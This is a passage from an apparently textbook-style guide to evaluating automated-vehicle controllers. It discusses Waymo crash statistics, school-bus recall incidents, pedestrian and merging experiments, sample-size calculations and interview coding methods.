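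The reward function heavily penalises the car for being in the crossing while a pedestrian is there, and it rewards speed. In the simulated runs that Gopalswamy and colleagues plot, the car never hit anyone, but it tended to keep its speed up, whereas human drivers in an earlier study slowed down first and then watched what the pedestrian did. The researchers interpret the car's speed as a signal that it intends to go first, and the cautious simulated pedestrian gave way.

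Such a car could pass the test plan's safety and legality checks while saving time in ways that disadvantage timid pedestrians. Comparing it with human drivers reveals this.

### Crash rates of deployed robotaxis

Once a fleet carries the public, its crash records cover far greater distances than track tests can. The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove with nobody at the wheel. The human benchmark combines police-reported crashes with state figures for miles driven, and the study sorts crashes into eleven groups by type.

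*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The trade outlet eWeek, in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, gives that reduction as 96 per cent, along with 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo's own researchers did the study, so an independent check of the results is important.

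In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

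The researchers spent most of their effort making the automated and human crashes comparable. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, while about half of all human crashes go unreported. The researchers therefore kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A deployed airbag counted, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not. Across all companies, 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

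With 64 crashes, the 68 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 59 to 75. That interval reflects only chance, and another team might have filtered the crashes differently. But Waymo's count would have to be about three times as high before its advantage disappeared, which is probably too large a difference for coding to explain. Real drivers also fail to report some crashes that a reasonable person would report, which makes the human crash rate look lower than it is.

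Insurance claims are another check, since they don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. When the comparison was limited to the latest human-driven cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

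The overall rate averages over large differences between cities. IIHS found Waymo's rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable. Its headline calls the human driver a "way too low" bar. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or asleep, so beating it does not establish that a car took reasonable care.

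IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, but a larger share of one type does not necessarily mean a higher risk of it. Suppose a fleet cuts total crashes from 100 to 32 and pedestrian crashes from 10 to 5. Pedestrian crashes then rise from 10 to 16 per cent of the total, although their number has halved.

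The figures also describe software that Waymo has since replaced. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, nearly five times the distance in the peer-reviewed study. A low average crash rate across earlier versions is weak evidence that the next update won't introduce a fault.

### A child hidden by stopped cars

One crash closely resembles the hidden crossing. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports the regulator's account that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, differ slightly. According to *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing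 school bus* (Land Line, 2026), she got out of a car in a queue at a junction and crossed quickly in front of it. The NTSB's investigation was still open in March 2026.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the pedestrian and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo seems to have assumed the same approach speed for the human driver. If so, the comparison tests how well the car braked, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing stopped cars outside a school.

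Speed squared falls in proportion to braking distance, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it from about √(17² − 6²), or 16 mph. By this rough calculation from Waymo's rounded figures, an approach about 1 mph slower might have avoided the contact, assuming that the child was in the same place when the car arrived. NHTSA is examining the car's intended behaviour around schools, including this choice of speed.

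### Stopped school buses

A crash count would also have missed a Waymo car passing a school bus that was showing its stop signals. The NTSB notes that Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after the incident, and it thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to a conflict between two design aims, stopping for school buses and staying out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

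The courtesy feature had existed earlier without causing this behaviour, which appeared only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A team could therefore change which value takes priority on the road by improving a prediction module, even if it left its ranking of values the same. This is a reason to repeat the legality tests after every update, including those that do not change the rules or rewards.

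Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

Blad reports, however, that cameras on Austin's school buses had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. In one on 12 January, according to Land Line's account of the NTSB's findings, the car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Testing only the software in the car would have missed this fault, so the requirement has to cover the remote staff as well.

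Waymo says it performs better around school buses than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company citing more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin, compared with at least two dozen by its own cars. These totals can't be compared without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. Waymo's two dozen violations in about half a school year would be the worse rate if its cars accounted for fewer than roughly one in 200 of those encounters. The 10,000 figure also dates from before the district reduced human violations.

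In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

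### Values that leave few records

Whether a vehicle obeyed the law is recorded only where someone or something observes it. Austin's buses carry cameras, but a failure to yield at the crossing hidden by a parked lorry would probably go unrecorded unless the company's own logs captured it. Breaches that cause no harm would probably go unrecorded in the same way. NHTSA describes a separate 2026 recall of Waymo software that could drive into closed motorway construction zones at speed, which raises the risk of a crash whether or not one has happened yet.

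Delay is easier to measure, provided that evaluators count the delay to everyone affected. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 and blocked other vehicles. If one of the blocked vehicles were an ambulance, the delay could harm a patient who would not appear in any crash report.

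Testing for fairness between districts requires finer data than companies usually publish. Waymo reports its mileage by metropolitan area, with 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta by June 2026. Citywide averages can't show whether residents of one neighbourhood wait longer for a ride, or whether its pedestrians face more of the risk.

Video can capture some courtesy. In Gopalswamy and colleagues' study, drivers waved pedestrians through in 138 of the 1,738 events, and did so less often when the car carried the self-driving sign. But a wave can be friendly or impatient, and the coding sheet has no column for the difference. Fear is even harder to detect in a log, because a pedestrian who steps back and waits may be frightened or merely polite, and the car's sensors record the same movement either way.

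## Experiments with people

Researchers can ask pedestrians about fear, which a car's log doesn't record. In an experiment, they can set up the same encounter for every participant and change only the controller. They first have to decide who takes part, which value each measure tests, where the encounters happen, what to compare the controller with and what to tell participants.

### Designing the study

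The people to recruit are the stakeholders in the conceptualisation, who for the hidden crossing are above all pedestrians. In practice, many researchers recruit whoever is nearby. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, recruited 54 participants, all aged 20 to 29, through a link distributed on a university campus. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a study of displays on the outside of automated cars, acknowledges that its mostly young students may not represent children or older people. This matters because a late-braking car is more dangerous to someone who crosses more slowly than a student.

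Results may not carry over between cities either. Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, sorted virtual crossings in Toronto and Newcastle into types ranging from risk-accepting to highly cautious. The mix of types differed significantly between automated and human-driven traffic in Newcastle, but not in Toronto.

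Each measure should correspond to a row of the test plan. A pedestrian's rating of the danger relates to perceived safety, and their waiting time at the kerb to their mobility. A general questionnaire about trust is harder to assign to a row, because high trust is a good result only if it is warranted.

The setting determines how much of the real controller people actually meet:

| Setting | What it allows | Main weakness for testing a controller |
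|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Occupants and other drivers can repeat a dangerous encounter | Nobody can get hurt, and they know it |
| Virtual reality | Pedestrians can step out in front of a car | The same, and walking may feel unnatural |
| Wizard-of-Oz | People meet a real vehicle before its software is ready | A person does the driving, not the controller |
| Closed course | People meet the real controller, sensors and brakes | Safety precautions change how the car or the people behave |

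In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human drives a vehicle that participants believe to be automated. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes how two researchers ran one with a street robot. One drove the robot and moved its flag with a gamepad, while the other listened to passers-by over a video call and chose the text on the robot's screen. The driver had a set of planned movements but could vary them in response to people. This makes encounters more natural, but the robot may behave rather differently from one participant to the next.

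If a car's hidden driver followed a fixed speed profile, the results would show how pedestrians respond to that profile, or to the belief that nobody is driving. They would not show how pedestrians respond to the controller, which may choose a different speed when a pedestrian hesitates. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) make this objection to the hidden-driver method in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, and note that many simulator studies have a similar problem because their "automated" cars follow a script.

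On a closed course, the real software can drive the vehicle, but this requires more precautions. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), 20 people in Japan crossed in front of a real automated vehicle while a researcher held a wireless emergency stop, which was never needed. The vehicle always took exactly 8 seconds to reach the crossing point, so the study could not show how a controller handles different approaches.

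A simpler controller and human drivers, the comparators used in simulation, are useful here too. If every participant encounters both controllers, researchers can compare each person's two ratings, and it matters less that some people are more timid than others. But people learn from the first controller how to deal with the second, so researchers have to vary the order between participants.

What participants are told beforehand can produce the result researchers are looking for. In *Pedestrians' Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023) surveyed 1,003 people around Philadelphia and Seattle, who imagined a street where none, half or all of the cars were driverless. In light traffic and good visibility, people seemed less worried about jaywalking if the cars were driverless. But only the groups with driverless cars had read, before choosing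 where to cross, that such cars can "stop for pedestrians automatically", and they may have been responding to that statement. Guerra and colleagues also warn that people may not do what they say they would.

A false warning can also change how someone perceives a car's driving. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues told 32 people in a driving simulator that their car might now hit a pedestrian, although it drove just as before. One participant thought the car had become more aggressive and was surprised to learn that the run was identical to an earlier one.

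Sripada (2020), in *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent*, showed participants videos of cars that moved sideways within their lane to signal whether they would yield. He explained the signal to some groups and left the others to work it out. All the groups became more willing to cross when a car signalled that it would yield, so the effect did not depend on the explanation.

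### How each measure can mislead

Even behaviour, which seems the most trustworthy evidence, can be hard to interpret because the same action can have more than one cause. Sripada's review of earlier research reports that pedestrians accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars, partly because they overestimate how long a fast car will take to arrive. A pedestrian who steps out early may therefore have misjudged the car rather than trusted it. A quick crossing is also ambiguous. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment with 200 young people in South Korea, in which those who perceived more risk took longer to set off and then hurried across.

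Sripada used a cheaper behavioural measure. His participants watched 28 videos online and held down a key for as long as they felt it was safe to cross. He kept 638 of the 945 participants after filtering out poor data. Holding a key is also closer to giving an opinion than to stepping into a road.

Continuous ratings show when people felt uneasy. Van Elburg and colleagues' participants turned a knob between 0, extremely uncomfortable, and 10, extremely comfortable. Their comfort fell while the car was cornering and braking, then recovered. A crossing pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort when the car drove more dynamically, but made no difference when it drove calmly. A single question after the ride would probably not have separated these moments. But people using a knob have to keep monitoring their own comfort, which they don't normally do, and pedestrians deciding whether to step out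 have little attention to spare for this.

Questionnaires don't interrupt the encounter, but people have to answer from memory. *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) used existing scales to measure perceived safety, trust and mental workload in 18 people. Such scales make studies easier to compare, although this safety scale comes from research on robots. Van Elburg and colleagues point out that people may also misread a question or give the answer they think looks best.

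Physiological signals are harder to fake than self-reports. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, responds quickly and is not under conscious control. It also rises with motion sickness and mental effort, so a jump does not show that somebody felt unsafe. Heart rate needs a longer recording, so it is less suitable for measuring a fright that lasts a second or two.

Facial expressions were even less informative in van Elburg and colleagues' experiment. They could analyse 24 of the 32 faces, and 15 of those showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. The software classified eight of the other nine as happy, and it never found fear to be the dominant emotion. An evaluator who relied on it might have wrongly concluded that people enjoyed the hard braking.

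The team also trained a neural network to predict perceived risk from skin conductance and the car's motion, and its predictions correlated well with people's reports. Later studies could therefore use the network instead of asking participants to report risk with the knob. But the network is trained to match those reports, so any bias in them carries over into its predictions.

### Merging with a car that might be automated

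Scarì and colleagues combined several of these measures in an experiment with a working controller. They argue that engineers usually test controllers on simulated drivers, while researchers who study people usually give them scripted cars. Their framework, drawn from research on human-robot interaction, divides an evaluation into four domains. For the experiment, they chose one measure from each:

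| Domain | What it covers | Measure in the experiment | Result with the automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | How the encounter affects the person, including trust, safety and comfort with the distance | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | Drivers felt safe less often |
| Interaction perception | Whether the person finds the car understandable, predictable and socially appropriate | Questionnaire after the drives | 13 of 20 noticed that some cars drove differently |
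| Interaction effort | How much attention and work the encounter demands | Time spent looking at the other car | Drivers looked for longer |
| Interaction ability | How well the car completes its task, notices people and recognises its own limits | Collisions, and who went first | More collisions, but not significantly more |

Twenty people took part in ten pairs. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals. One car was on a motorway and the other on a slip road joining it, with a speed limit of 80 km/h. Cruise control held both cars' speeds until the participants took over at the start of the merging lane, so that the encounters began in much the same way.

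After ten practice runs, each participant drove 40 trials in random order, half on the motorway and half on the slip road. In each position, they met the other participant ten times and an automated car ten times. Scarì and colleagues told participants that they would only meet each other, to keep opinions about automation out of the results. Noise-cancelling headphones stopped the pairs from talking.

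The automated cars were green and grey, and the participants' own cars were yellow and blue, so people could describe the cars afterwards without knowing which were automated. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the green and grey cars "aggressive, reckless".

The colours also let people learn during the experiment. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, seven said they became more cautious, while five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. One of those five used a car's colour to foresee dangerous behaviour. So by the later trials, some people were responding to what they had learned about cars of that colour as well as to what the car was doing. Most participants were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology who already knew about automated vehicles, and a few may have guessed the truth. They were asked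 five questions afterwards, but not whether they had guessed.

Participants spent significantly longer looking at the automated car from both positions. Scarì and colleagues interpret this as a higher workload, which is plausible, but they used the total looking time from when drivers took control until the merging car crossed the lane marking. If merging with the automated car took longer, participants would have had more time to look at it even if they paid it no more attention per second. Dividing looking time by the length of each merge would distinguish the two explanations.

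The ratings of perceived safety agree with the comments. When the merging car crossed the marking, drivers felt safe less often and unsafe more often if the other car was automated. Scarì and colleagues highlight the trials in which the participant was merging, and suspect that the automated car's unpredictable and jerky driving was the cause.

### Fourteen collisions

Scarì and colleagues report these collisions, out of 200 trials in each condition:

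| Participant's position | Other driver human | Other driver automated |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2 | 5 |
| Slip road | 1 | 6 |

They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the automated car did not significantly increase the risk. But with so few collisions, the test could have missed even a large increase. If all 800 trials were independent and equally risky, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

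The 400 human trials were probably 200 drives, each counted once for each driver. When two participants merged with each other, one was on the motorway and the other on the slip road, so the same drive belongs in both human conditions. Each of the ten pairs made 20 such drives, which gives 200. In the automated trials, each participant encountered a separate automated car, so there were 400 drives.

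The researchers recorded 2 collisions in one human condition and 1 in the other. If they had counted these collisions from both sides too, the two numbers would be the same, so there were most likely three collisions in 200 drives. That rate is 1.5 per cent, compared with 2.75 per cent for the automated car. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

On this reading, the 95 per cent interval runs from about half the human collision rate to ten times it. The true interval is wider, because this one was calculated as if repeated drives by the same 20 people were independent. A team would need about 770 independent drives of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 1 to 3 per cent. The experiment therefore does not show whether the automated car collides more or less often than human drivers.

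The human collision rate of one in 67 merges also casts doubt on the simulator's realism, because drivers on real motorways collide far less often. The headsets showed no rear-view mirrors, so people had to turn their heads, and wearing the headsets tired them. The comparison between human and automated cars may still be informative, but the rates are a poor guide to how often either would collide on real roads.

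Scarì and colleagues left all 14 collisions out of their further analysis because they wanted to describe typical merges and worried that extreme cases would distort the averages. The choice is reasonable for that purpose but not for judging safety, because it removes the encounters that matter most, as does averaging over only successful simulated runs.

In this case the exclusion probably made the automated car look slightly better, because it removed 11 bad encounters in which people are unlikely to have felt safe with that car. So the exclusion does not explain why people felt less safe with the automated car. An evaluator could avoid the problem by reporting the ratings both with and without the collisions.

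### Which controller, and whose values?

The controller used in the experiment differed slightly from the published one. Scarì and colleagues gave it a more realistic model of how a car moves, changed its acceleration and steering limits, and then had to re-tune the weights in its reward function. The abrupt speed changes that people complained about could come from the original design or from the new weights. Repeating some of the trials with several sets of weights would help show which.

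The measures also came from research on human-robot interaction rather than from a statement of what this controller was for. The results show that the car made merging harder for the people around it, but not that it failed to realise its designers' values, because nobody had derived requirements from those values. Legality, for instance, has no measure of its own in the experiment.

For the hidden crossing, a team should start from its own conceptualisation and use the four domains to look for gaps. Considering interaction effort, for example, would show that the test plan has no row for the effort a pedestrian makes when they have to stare at an approaching car to work out whether it will stop.

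### How many people?

Twenty participants may be enough to detect a large effect, but not a medium one. Researchers often express the size of an effect as d. When every participant experiences both controllers, d is the average difference between each participant's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If participants rate one controller 1 point lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, d is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

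Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. For 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent threshold, the number of people needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² + 2

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the statistical power. The 2 corrects for small samples. With d at 0.5, n is 33.4, which rounds up to 34.

| Size of effect (d) | People needed |
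|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 15 |

A study with 20 people has only about 56 per cent power to detect a medium effect. If half the participants experienced one controller and half the other, detecting a medium difference between the groups would take about 64 people in each.

Extra trials are only a partial substitute for extra people, as with the ten drivers in Gopalswamy and colleagues' field study.

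A non-significant result does not show that two controllers are equally good. To show that one is no worse, the team has to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. This also takes about 34 people if the controllers are equal, the acceptable difference is 1 point and the standard deviation is again 2 points.

### Two experiments with pedestrians

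Ye and colleagues studied a crossing where the danger comes from a car that the pedestrian can't see. In virtual reality, each participant crossed a two-lane, one-way road 11 times, using a handheld controller to walk. Two automated vehicles, either both trucks or both cars, stopped in the near lane. An automated car approached in the far lane at 50 km/h and either yielded or kept going. Eight crossings covered every combination of trucks or cars, sun or rain, and yielding or not. The other three tested warnings in the most dangerous combination.

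After each crossing, participants rated the danger in each lane from 1 to 10. In the near lane, they rated it about 3 points higher with trucks than with cars. But they also seem to have been more careful with trucks, as they left a larger margin in dry weather. In rain, this extra margin largely disappeared.

In the far lane, the trucks raised the ratings by only 1 point but cut pedestrians' time advantage over the hidden car by about 1.5 seconds. Time advantage is how much sooner the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths cross. The loss of safety was in the far lane, but an evaluator who looked only at the ratings would think the trucks mainly made the near lane more dangerous.

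Ye and colleagues attribute 27 per cent of the lost time advantage to people entering the far lane later, and the rest to the blocked view. The total is more convincing than this split, because the researchers controlled which vehicles people met but not when they entered the lane. The total also needs checking, because at least one of the printed figures for time advantage must be wrong. A standard deviation of 3.65 seconds is impossible with a mean of 1.43 and a range of 0.01 to 8.81.

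The cars in that experiment followed a script, whereas Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, let a real controller respond to people in a controlled test area. If a car always yields, pedestrians may learn to step out every time, and the car may never get anywhere. Their controller therefore treats each encounter as a game of chicken. Every half second it chooses between full and half speed, partly at random, and it becomes more likely to slow down as the car and pedestrian get closer. Pedestrians have a reason to give way because the car might always keep going.

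Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle could go no faster than 0.2 m/s, so the researchers also slowed the pedestrians by having them place one foot on every floor tile. Participants knew that the vehicle would adjust its speed to them and that a person on board could stop it. That person was important because the software removed pedestrians from the map it used to avoid obstacles.

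When the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57 per cent of the time. Soni and Fox then worked out how much delay people seemed willing to accept to avoid a collision. The best fit was 3 seconds, compared with the 100 seconds they had programmed into the vehicle. People would presumably accept more than 3 seconds of delay to avoid being hit by a car. Soni and Fox suggest that participants were protecting their personal space as well as avoiding contact.

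The precautions changed how people behaved. The person on board made three emergency stops, and all three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing that person and would not have been so aggressive without the safeguard.

Soni and Fox mainly wanted to know whether their model describes pedestrians, which did not require a second controller. To find out whether their controller serves mobility better than one that always yields, a team would have to test both. The team would also have to ask pedestrians how the encounters felt and check whether the vehicle ever went first when the law required it to yield.

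### A study of the crossing controller

Tests of the hidden crossing should start in virtual reality, where people can safely step out from behind the lorry into traffic moving at full speed. The actual controller should drive the virtual car, using simulated sensor readings and the delay and braking rate measured on the track. Participants should walk across a real room instead of using a handheld device, since their walking speed affects the result.

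The team would compare the controller with the speed limit derived from the stopping distance and with human drivers in a linked simulator, like the one Scarì and colleagues built. It would need enough drivers that the results don't just reflect a few people's habits. All the cars should look the same, with dark windows.

Before anyone crosses, the team fixes what would count as a failure:

| Value | Measure | Claim to test |
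|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | Pedestrian's rating from 0 to 10 after each crossing | On average, at most 1 point below the rating for human drivers |
| Safety | Stopping margin until the sensors can see the whole crossing | At least 1 m throughout every approach |
| Legality | Times the car enters the crossing while the pedestrian is in it | Zero |
| Mobility (pedestrian) | Waiting time at the kerb | On average, at most 2 s longer than with human drivers |

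As before, the thresholds are examples. The ratings and the waiting time are two comparisons with human drivers, so the team might use a stricter threshold of 2.5 per cent for each. That raises the number of people needed from 34 to about 41. The three kinds of driver can appear in six orders, so 42 participants would allow seven people for each order. The participants should include older people, people who walk slowly and, with their parents' consent, some children. The team would need to recruit more people from any of these groups to draw firm conclusions about that group separately.

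The instructions can be honest without revealing the comparison: "A person or a computer may be driving. Either may fail to stop." Afterwards, the team asks participants who they thought was driving and why. If most could tell, their opinions about automation may have influenced the ratings.

Each person makes eight crossings with each kind of driver, four from behind the lorry and four in plain view. If the ratings drop only behind the lorry, the problem is probably how the car handles the blind spot. The 42 people make 336 crossings with each kind of driver. Even if the controller hit no one in all of them, its true collision rate could be as high as 0.9 per cent, so simulation remains the better source of evidence about rare failures.

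A smaller group could then watch the real car on a closed course. They would stand behind a barrier near the kerb while the car approached a dummy in the crossing, and give the same ratings. The car could drive at its normal speed because nobody would be in its path. If people ranked the controllers differently on the track than in virtual reality, the team should find out why before relying on the virtual ratings.

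## Interviews and field observation

If pedestrians in the crossing study rate the new controller 2 points below human drivers, the team knows that the controller has failed on perceived safety, but not what to change. The car may have braked too late, stopped too close, or started rolling before people had reached the far kerb. Each fault needs a different repair, and asking the pedestrians is often the quickest way to find out which one occurred.

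Open questions can also reveal gaps in the test plan, because a questionnaire only collects answers to questions its designers thought of. The plan for the hidden crossing has no row for dignity. It also omits the driver of the parked lorry, who may step into the road behind it several times a day while unloading. Talking to people at the kerb might reveal these gaps, but checking results against pass thresholds would not.

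### Choosing people and asking questions

A random sample is a poor way to find unusual experiences. If one pedestrian in ten has a particular problem with the car, 20 random interviews have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one such person. If the problem affects one in a hundred, the chance is 18 per cent. Investigators therefore choose people who differ from one another: a wheelchair user, a blind pedestrian, a parent with a pushchair, a lorry driver, a cyclist, someone who now avoids the crossing. They can't use the answers to estimate how common a problem is, so five complaints from 20 hand-picked people do not mean that a quarter of pedestrians would complain.

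Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) suggest in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* that investigators list as many groups of indirect stakeholders as possible. Investigators then prioritise groups that the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and large groups that it affects somewhat.

In a semi-structured interview, the investigator prepares questions but also follows up whatever the person brings up. The prepared questions come from the conceptualisation, so that each one bears on a value or a conflict in it. At the crossing, they might be:

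1. What happened when you crossed just now?
2. Is it all right or not all right that the car kept moving until you stepped out? Why?
3. Some people want cars to slow down for every parked lorry, because somebody may be behind it. Others want them to slow only for people they can detect, because the delays add up. Whose view is closer to yours?
4. Would you answer differently if every car on this street drove that way?
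5. What should I have asked about?

The second and third questions follow forms that Friedman and colleagues recommend, and the fourth adapts their technique of varying the scale of a technology. The first question is open because the later ones reveal which values the investigator has in mind. It is also about an event rather than "safety" or "trust", because Friedman and colleagues warn that people hold concepts that they cannot reflect on directly, so a question like "What is trust?" often yields little information.

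Asking "Why?" after an answer can reveal the value behind it. In Friedman and colleagues' illustration, an older person objects to a video system that lets relatives check on them. Asked why, the person says they are happy for the family to know that visitors come, but not who they are. Asked why again, the person says that a new friend is none of the family's business. Without these follow-up questions, an investigator would have recorded a dislike of video and missed the concern about privacy.

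Interviewers can also ask people to imagine themselves in another role. In one project that Friedman and colleagues describe, participants considered a phone app for monitoring teenagers, first as a parent who used it and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent used it. Interviewers could likewise ask a passenger who likes how briskly the car passes the lorry to consider the manoeuvre from the pedestrian's point of view.

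### Coding what people said

Investigators then code the transcripts, labelling each passage by topic so that they can compare interviewees. Friedman and colleagues recommend a written manual that gives each code a label, a definition and up to three examples. Some codes come from the conceptualisation and others from the interviews. One code for the crossing might be "hurried", defined as moving faster than one wanted because of the car.

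Two people should code the same passages without conferring, and report how well they agree. The raw percentage can look too good when a code is rare. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, both coders apply "hurried" to 8, each applies it alone to another 4, and neither applies it to the remaining 84. They agree on 92 per cent. But each uses the code 12 per cent of the time, so two people who applied it at random at that rate would agree on about 79 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

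κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low value often means that the definition is vague. The coders can then discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definition and try it on new passages, since recoding the old ones would mostly test whether they remember what they decided.

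Once investigators think they see a pattern, they should look for people who don't fit it. If pedestrians seem to feel unsafe because the car brakes late, the investigators should look for someone who felt calm when it did. That person might meet the car often and have learnt that it always stops. In that case, the ratings depend on experience as well as braking, and a study of newcomers would give a different result from a study of people used to the car.

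### Tesla drivers who felt safe anyway

The most useful passages in a study of Tesla drivers are exceptions of this kind. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which requires the driver to keep watching and be ready to take over. The original interviewers recruited 103 people through social media and spoke to them over Zoom, and 99 interviews were usable.

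Suryana and colleagues analysed the interviews using the concept of meaningful human control, the idea that people, not machines, should remain morally responsible for what an automated system does. It has two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, as when a driver wants a smooth lane change and the car makes one. "Tracing" requires that at least one person can be connected to the outcome. The study used only tracking, which engineers can also use to score a car's planned path.

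A program searched the transcripts for words about driving, such as "brake", with a word such as "safe", "comfort" or "trust" close by. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it. Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, their counts are:

| How the driver felt | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
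|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

In 13 passages, drivers felt safe although the car had not tracked their reasons. One driver felt "very safe" because he kept his foot on the accelerator and could override sudden braking. Another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast, and said he had never felt unsafe. These drivers were rating the car together with their own ability to correct it. Passengers in a driverless taxi and a pedestrian behind a lorry can't correct the car, so they can't feel safe for the same reason. If the drivers had been asked only "How safe did you feel?", they would have given the car a good score even though it had not tracked their reasons.

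The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. When a driver says the car braked for no reason and felt unsafe, the same statement is the source for both the braking and the feeling, so the two were never measured separately. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding data from the cars, which would help. Their search words for feelings also include "happy", "relax" and "glad" but no word for fear, so the program could have missed a driver who said the braking was terrifying.

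Some classifications are open to question too. One driver liked that the car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, whereas human drivers sometimes give only a couple of blinks. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because the car behaved differently from a human driver. Another coder might well have counted it as a success. The paper does not report how many people coded the passages or how often they agreed.

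The researchers considered only the driver's reasons, which they acknowledge as a limitation. One driver distrusted the car because it would slam on the brakes when it detected a pedestrian on a crosswalk. This counts against the car when only the driver's reasons are considered, but the pedestrian might have welcomed the braking.

### Blind passengers and dignity

*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups in Australia with sixteen blind and low-vision people. Each group talked for half an hour, spent 50 minutes in a people carrier on real roads, and then discussed how a car should communicate with them. A human driver stood in for the automation and did not speak to the passengers, although they knew he was there.

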